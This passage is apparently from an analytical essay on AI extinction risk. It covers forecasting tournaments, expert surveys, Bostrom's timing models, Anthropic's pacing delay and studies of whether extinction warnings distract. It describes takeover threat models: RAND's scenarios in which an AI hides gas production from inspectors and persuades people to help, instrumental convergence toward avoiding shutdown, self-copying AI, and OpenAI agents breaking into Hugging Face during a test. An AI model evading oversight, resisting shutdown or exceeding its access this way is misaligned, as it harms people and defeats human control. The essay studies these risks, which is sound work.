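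Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Because these dangers are very different, many of the answers probably reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

The sample of experts was also skewed. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 51 per cent dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Experts who already took extinction seriously may have been the most likely to sign up and stay.

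People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was, the median answer was about 5 per cent among those answering in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million among those answering in odds after seeing examples of rare events. Trained forecasters are presumably much more consistent, but the institute did not test this in the tournament. Its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent, which may also have influenced the answers.

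### Why more argument did not help

Some participants complained that the tournament's debates were slow and shallow, so the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Most of them spent between 50 and 100 hours on the question. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. The two groups came to understand each other's arguments well but hardly changed their estimates.

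The organisers then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The answer to the best single question they found would, on average, narrow the gap of nearly 25 percentage points by only about one point. Both groups would be worried if independent evaluators found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would then raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, but they thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance of that finding by 2030.

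Both groups thought AI would probably outdo people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics were much less worried than the other group about this century, but the two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were similar. The worried group saw a 40 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI in that time, and the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance. A very bad outcome meant extinction, or the loss of at least half the population with a large fall in well-being.

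### How accurate the short-range forecasts were

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could check by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three tests of AI's knowledge and reasoning, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

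By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a formula that extended existing trends.

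The superforecasters' record on the AI questions does not show that they also underestimated the danger from AI. The institute found almost no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The four AI questions were also not fully independent, because faster progress than expected would make all four forecasts less accurate.

The errors still count against low estimates based on the expectation that AI would develop slowly this century. The belief that people will keep control of even very capable systems has not yet been tested. The next large group of questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

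### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which took place in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI journals and conferences the year before, and made up about 15 per cent of those contacted. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

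One version of the question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent among the audience of a Harvard event, who were asked a similar question before it began. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the tenfold difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

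The researchers were experts in building AI, not in predicting its effects, and their other answers show how much wording can affect a forecast. They expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. They also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the hardest kind, and this year's proofs show that estimate was far too long.

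Many of them had also thought little about the danger itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to the argument for a ban. Experts who had not heard of it did not necessarily underestimate the risk, since they might have rejected the idea on hearing it. But their estimates are little evidence of how strong the argument is.

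Estimates by well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some are estimates of extinction and others of any permanent loss of control. Campaigners and journalists often quote such lists, but the tournament gives a good reason to prefer the median of a large group to the estimate of any one person, however distinguished.

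### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The newest studies mostly estimate the risk of disasters smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent.

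A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so these figures are less alarming than they sound next to the tournament's. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on its financial losses. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance, even with sensible precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 70 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, and the experts may also have found it hard to give a very low number to any danger that sounded serious.

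The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| Speed of AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
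|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15 per cent, and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. The chance of extinction must be lower than these figures, but the institute did not ask how much lower.

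Experts and superforecasters now agree more than they did about how important AI will be. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters by about twice as much. The superforecasters' most common forecast was at first that AI would be as important as credit cards in 2040 (38 per cent), and later that it would be as important as electricity (43 per cent). Both groups probably changed their views more because they saw AI improve than because of argument, which had little effect in 2022.

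In LEAP's first round, the institute asked what share of the panel would later say that each speed of progress had come true. It then reported the answers as the probability of each speed. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected this after a reader pointed out the mistake.

People who lead organisations in this field are much more pessimistic than any of these panels. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 of them was a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They have studied the question longest, but most of them also chose their work because they thought the risk was high.

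### Likelier than a car crash?

In April 2016 *The Atlantic* told readers that human extinction was more than five times as likely as a road accident to kill the typical person. The claim came from a report by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group with roots in effective altruism. The calculation starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.999 to the power of 100, or 0.905, which leaves a risk of about 9.5 per cent. Roughly 1 American in 9,400, or about 0.01 per cent, dies in a crash each year. Extinction therefore looked nearly ten times as likely as a crash to kill someone in a given year, which made "more than five times" seem cautious.

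The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1 per cent was an assumption rather than an estimate. It came from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government. Stern had to decide how much less to count a benefit that arrives later. He thought the only good reason to count it less was that future people might not exist, so he included a small annual chance of extinction in his model.

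*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman's reply to a journalist's questions, describes what happened to the figure next. The text of the Oxford report said that Stern had "suggested" the figure, which was just about true. But a large quotation on a separate page called it an "estimate", and the magazine built an article on that. After a critic traced the mistake on Tumblr, the Global Priorities Project published a correction and asked the magazine to do the same. The magazine's correction gave the assumption as .01, ten times too high.

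Humanity's survival record was a reason to doubt Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year. That is about fourteen times the highest natural rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider possible, so nearly all of the risk would have to come from modern technology, and Stern had offered no evidence about technological risk. Shulman and Thornley's more recent comparison with car accidents is better because it starts from figures that Ord meant as estimates. But those figures are still one person's judgement, and comparing them with road deaths, which officials count, makes them look more reliable than they are.

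### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer, who distrusted numerical forecasts, asked whether AI could cause extinction at all. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team then tried to disprove this by examining three possible methods of extinction.

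Nuclear war would not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They could not hit everyone, irradiate all the farmland or raise as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the survivors might rebuild.

Disease was more worrying. The team thought a few thousand survivors could revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and even one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected. But an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off.

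The third method was to change the climate deliberately. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange their production without inspectors noticing.

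The team thinks none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep working after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps without intending to.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had taken control would have no need to hurry. It could make some people kill others, or track down isolated survivors over centuries. This is a good objection to the idea that scattered communities would be safe, but it assumes the takeover, which is the most disputed step in the argument. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would also reject the first of the RAND team's four conditions, because they think people might die as a side effect of some other goal.

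The RAND team considered only methods that people already understand and did not try to estimate how likely any of them was. Its work is still more informative than another survey in one respect, because it identifies things governments can act on. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, controls on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would be worthwhile even if no AI ever turned against people.

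### Ranking, precaution and the limits of the numbers

The estimates support a rough ranking, with man-made risks far above natural ones. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risks can plausibly be, and even the superforecasters put extinction from AI well above Ord's figure for all natural risks combined. AI also ranks first or joint first in all four columns of the earlier table, but that agreement is weaker evidence because the groups had read much of the same material.

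The estimates rank AI as the greatest risk but disagree on the order of the others. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war about seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. A donor can use the figures to choose AI safety over asteroid defence, but not to choose between vaccines and arms control.

The estimates also support some precaution. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. Governments spend large sums on smaller dangers, and the superforecasters favoured spending more on AI risk. An expected toll of that size justifies measures that are cheap or have other benefits, provided they remove a reasonable share of the risk.

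These estimates do not show whether advanced AI should be halted, because none of the surveys measured how much a halt would reduce the risk or what people would lose by it. Vermeer opposes a shutdown because people value AI's benefits and the danger is so uncertain, but this is his own judgement, which his team's study did not test. At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a halt could easily be worthwhile even if people lost a great deal by it. At 0.4 per cent it might still be, but the case would depend much more on how well the halt worked. Informed people hold both views of the risk, and they still disagree after months of argument.

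## Whether to speed up, steer or stop dangerous technologies

The camps disagree about a halt partly because they hope to gain different things from new technology. The table shows what four camps want done about superintelligence and three biological technologies. Gene synthesis means making DNA to order. Heritable gene editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change.

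| Technology | Existential-risk funders | Campaigns for an AI ban | Transhumanists | Technoprogressives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Divided: most money goes to making AI safer, some to seeking a prohibition | Stop until someone shows it is safe | Divided: More and Goertzel oppose a halt, Yudkowsky wants one | Public control and shared gains; no agreed view on a halt |
| Gene synthesis | Screen all orders and customers | Mostly silent | No agreed policy; More's proactionary principle would allow proportionate limits | License users and track the machines |
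| Heritable gene editing | Mostly silent | Silent as groups; Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to produce geniuses | Let parents choose it once it is safe | Allow it under safety rules, with fair access |
| Life extension | Mostly silent, apart from a few research grants | Silent | Speed it up | Speed it up with public money and give everyone access |

The groups organised around extinction have firm policies only on technologies that a few people could use to kill everyone else. They say little about embryo editing or anti-ageing drugs, because these mainly affect the people treated and their descendants. Transhumanists and technoprogressives want both, and disagree mostly about who should approve them and who should pay.

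Superintelligence is the only technology in the table that some people want to hasten and others want to ban, and transhumanists themselves disagree about it. Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known supporters of a ban, may not want it to be permanent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they seem to favour building a superintelligence after a very long delay, with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Transhumanists who expect superintelligence to cure ageing think a long halt would itself cause many deaths, so much of the dispute is about how much harm a delay would do.

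### A percentage point for ten million years

Someone who wants as many good lives as possible seems to have a strong reason to speed up technological development. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars and that 10¹⁰ people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. If each person lives for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, every second of delay in settling these stars loses more than ten trillion lives.

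Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. If space settlement would last a billion years, raising the chance of achieving it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years. By the same reasoning, cutting the risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would justify a delay of a century.

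Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's other calculations also applies here. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would gain about five years of human life rather than ten million.

The argument also leaves out the risk of waiting. Ord's figures for dangers other than AI come to about 7 per cent a century. If a well-designed superintelligence would remove those dangers, a century's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about seven percentage points to break even. Binder (2021) compared the two kinds of danger in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

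### The price of delay for people now alive

In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom considers someone who cares only about people who exist. If none of those people will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would cost each of them about 40 years of life. He calls that a large disaster, of roughly the same order as world poverty and disease. If new technology might arrive in time to save existing people from old age, someone with this view has a reason to want it soon, but must weigh the risk that people die waiting for it against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

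About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would therefore prevent an expected 80 million deaths, roughly the number that now occur in 16 months. If a technology would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by 16 months would result in about as many deaths as that cut in risk would prevent.

No technology would prevent every death. Aubrey de Grey estimates that causes that rarely kill the young account for 100,000 deaths a day, or about 37 million a year. If AI prevented only those deaths, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 26 months. The table gives the longest delay worth accepting for three cuts in risk. The smallest cut equals the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from AI, and the largest equals the 10 per cent risk on which MIRI bases its weaker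 argument.

| Share of deaths the technology would prevent | Risk falls by 0.38 points | By 1 point | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 16 months | 13 years |
| Half | 1 year | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| A tenth | 5 years | 13 years | More than a century |

The figures for the longest delays are very approximate, because many people now alive would die before those delays ended. Still, the table shows why people who agree about the risk can disagree about a halt. At a 10 per cent risk, a 30-year halt that removed all the danger would be worthwhile only if AI would have prevented less than about 45 per cent of deaths.

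A slow introduction would not reduce the harm done by delay. If cures took ten years to reach everyone, starting a year late would still delay the end of the rollout by a year.

Counting deaths makes sense if the technology would end ageing, because someone killed in a catastrophe and someone who died just before the cure would lose the same long future. But if it only gave each dying patient another ten years, extinction would take more from the average person, about 40 years of life. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify more than five years of delay, even if the technology helped every patient.

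### Bostrom's 2026 model

Bostrom's 2026 paper treats the same question more formally, again leaving out future generations. It begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

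Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of death for any prize, and Bostrom's later models allow for this reluctance. He also asks when to launch, which is a more useful question. While people wait, some die of ordinary causes, but safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after *t* years, where

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

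Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is the best choice under the model. The table shows the formula's results with Bostrom's death rates.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
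|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. The eight-month wait is an example of the trade-off between reducing risk and losing lives to delay. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a year's research lowers it by two percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the delay kills about 2 per cent of people who would otherwise have survived, which roughly cancels the gain.

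The weakest assumption is that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Bostrom chose this rate because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but the present rate is only about 0.75 per cent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. If the model uses the present rate, and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a 10 per cent risk justifies waiting almost five years instead of launching at once, and a 20 per cent risk justifies waiting about eleven years instead of eight months. These waits are slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, the correction makes the model favour a pause much more than Bostrom's results suggest.

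Bostrom then allows the pace of safety research to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because they can study the system and use it to help with the research. On this model, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then waiting a few months or years before full deployment.

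This plan depends on developers being able to contain the system while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the testing period may not be safe. Commercial pressure on a company to go ahead would also be greatest during that period.

Progress against ageing that did not need superintelligence would greatly reduce the number of people who die while superintelligence is delayed. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then spend 50 years on AI safety with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would cause today. Groups that fear superintelligence therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing, although most have shown little interest in it.

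The model also implies that older people should want an earlier launch, because they have less time left. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician aged 58, does not want one. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Many people also want their children and humanity to outlive them, which a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves out. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a decision about what is best overall would have to include other factors. He had planned to analyse the effect on existential risk too, but set that analysis aside.

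### Steering by changing the order

Differential technological development is an alternative to speeding everything up or stopping it. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes it as slowing harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive matters. For example, reliable screening of DNA orders can be built into every cheap DNA-printing machine if the screening is developed first, but if it comes ten years after the machines, thousands of unprotected ones will already be in use.

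The principle suits biology fairly well, because respirators and air filters are of little use to an attacker, but it is harder to apply to AI. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. This made the models better at following instructions, but it also made them much better products, which helped start the race that many of those researchers now fear. Funders who want to speed up only safety have to consider whether a company could sell the work they fund. Slowing AI may also be harder than slowing mirror life, from which few people stood to profit.

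### The vulnerable world and the price of policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that do great good, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but he thinks this may be luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, some people would have, and cities might not have survived.

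His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments have little ability to prevent crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will always want to do harm. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so it need not involve extinction.

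If a technology let a lone attacker kill millions, police would have to stop every such attack in advance. If a new weapon rewarded whichever country struck first, better policing within countries would not help, and governments would need some way to restrain one another. Complete protection against both dangers would require very thorough surveillance and effective world government.

Cremer and Kemp fear that an autocrat would take over such a system, which is an especially strong objection to Bostrom's argument because he counts a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of a black ball that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects this century, and that total surveillance would halve it. If surveillance also brought a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, the total risk would rise to about 5 per cent. Nobody can estimate either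 the chance of a black ball or the chance of tyranny well. Critics add that a government able to watch everyone could stay in power without protecting its people from pandemics, and might even cause one. They point out that vaccines and protective equipment reduce the danger without giving anyone that power.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build such a system now. A comment on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that the strength of the case for surveillance and world government is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Even a high probability would not justify these measures if they were likely to be worse than the danger.

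How much policing a ban needs depends on how many people could cause the disaster. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would mostly watch data centres, not whole populations. If better methods let someone train a superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, a ban would need surveillance much closer to what Bostrom describes. That possibility is a reason to act while training one still takes large data centres, but also to doubt that a ban could last forever without becoming oppressive.

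### What one company's delay achieves

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. He said this was mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were also moving to safety work.

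Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

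The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of these measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four.

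Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but the estimated 126-day delay from his proposed 60-day rule is well short of that. The two sets of estimates are not independent, and nobody has tested the group's model against a real slowdown.

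If a technology that prevented every death arrived two and a half days later, about 400,000 more people would die. Cutting extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points would save as many of the people now alive. Six weeks of better security could plausibly achieve that cut, for instance by stopping a less careful developer from stealing the model. The benefit would come from how Anthropic uses the six weeks, since a delay of two and a half days gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare.

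Bostrom thinks a pause of this kind, in which a leading developer gives up some of its lead, has fewer dangers than a government moratorium or an international ban. It needs no enforcement agency, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A moratorium might exempt the armed forces and push the work into secret military projects, while a worldwide ban might become permanent. But a voluntary pause can't last longer than the company's lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

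*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July appeal to the American government by employees of AI companies, calls for international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious about a deal. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which no single company or country can provide.

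Other critics object to Anthropic choosing the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Häggström compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

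Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions to attract staff and customers. If they did, or if Congress required a longer wait, Anthropic's six-week delay would matter much more. But rivals could use the six weeks to catch up, leaving Anthropic less room to pause when its models are more dangerous.

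## Whether warning of extinction works

Congress is unlikely to make AI companies slow down unless legislators or their voters take the danger seriously, and campaigners have relied heavily on public warnings to persuade them. Some critics think these warnings distract from the harm AI already does through surveillance, biased decisions and lost work. Some people who share the campaigners' fears worry instead that talk of extinction leaves most listeners unmoved.

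### The argument that warnings distract

In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The House of Lords has also said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

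Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn such complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases excitement about AI and investment in it
- technology executives dominate debates about policy while asking to regulate themselves
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
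- politicians write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

For each effect blamed on warnings of extinction, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and they usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

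Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harms may give priority to removing biased and abusive text from training data, which may do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they have a stake in the question. Their reply is good on investment but weaker on politics, where a few Californian bills and one executive order are a small sample. Nobody knows how much more politicians would have done about present harms if they had never heard warnings of extinction.

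### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

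Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
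| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result favours the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not appear again in the third and largest experiment. If anything, the extinction headlines made some readers slightly more worried about AI in general.

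Surveys of the whole population also give little sign that warnings of extinction distract people from technology's other harms. In 2026, after three years of prominent warnings, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Far more were concerned about its effects on misinformation (84 per cent), privacy (83 per cent) and government surveillance (76 per cent).

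These experiments do not measure what legislators or donors do. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could give high scores to all of them, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend the same day on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments leave open how warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. To measure those effects, researchers would have to count hearings, staff and grants, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. They would also have to find out where the money came from, because a donor who switches from malaria nets to AI safety has taken nothing from research on biased algorithms.

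### Fight for the Future

Some organisations have taken up both concerns. Fight for the Future is a digital-rights group known for its campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare. On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, it published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement by its director, Evan Greer. Greer asks for strict laws that hold companies to account for the harm they have already done and prevent more, and calls unregulated AI an existential threat to "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself".

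She does not trust the executives who were then calling for a pause, and wants lawmakers to listen to independent researchers and the communities most affected. The statement answers the complaint that talk of extinction puts executives in charge of the debate, because a group can accept that the technology is dangerous and still reject the companies' advice on how to handle it.

The two concerns are harder to combine in a law. Greer wants rules that do not undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and change, while many people who fear superintelligence would keep the most capable models out of public hands. A group that worries about both dangers eventually has to choose between these positions.

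### Why extinction does not seem uniquely bad

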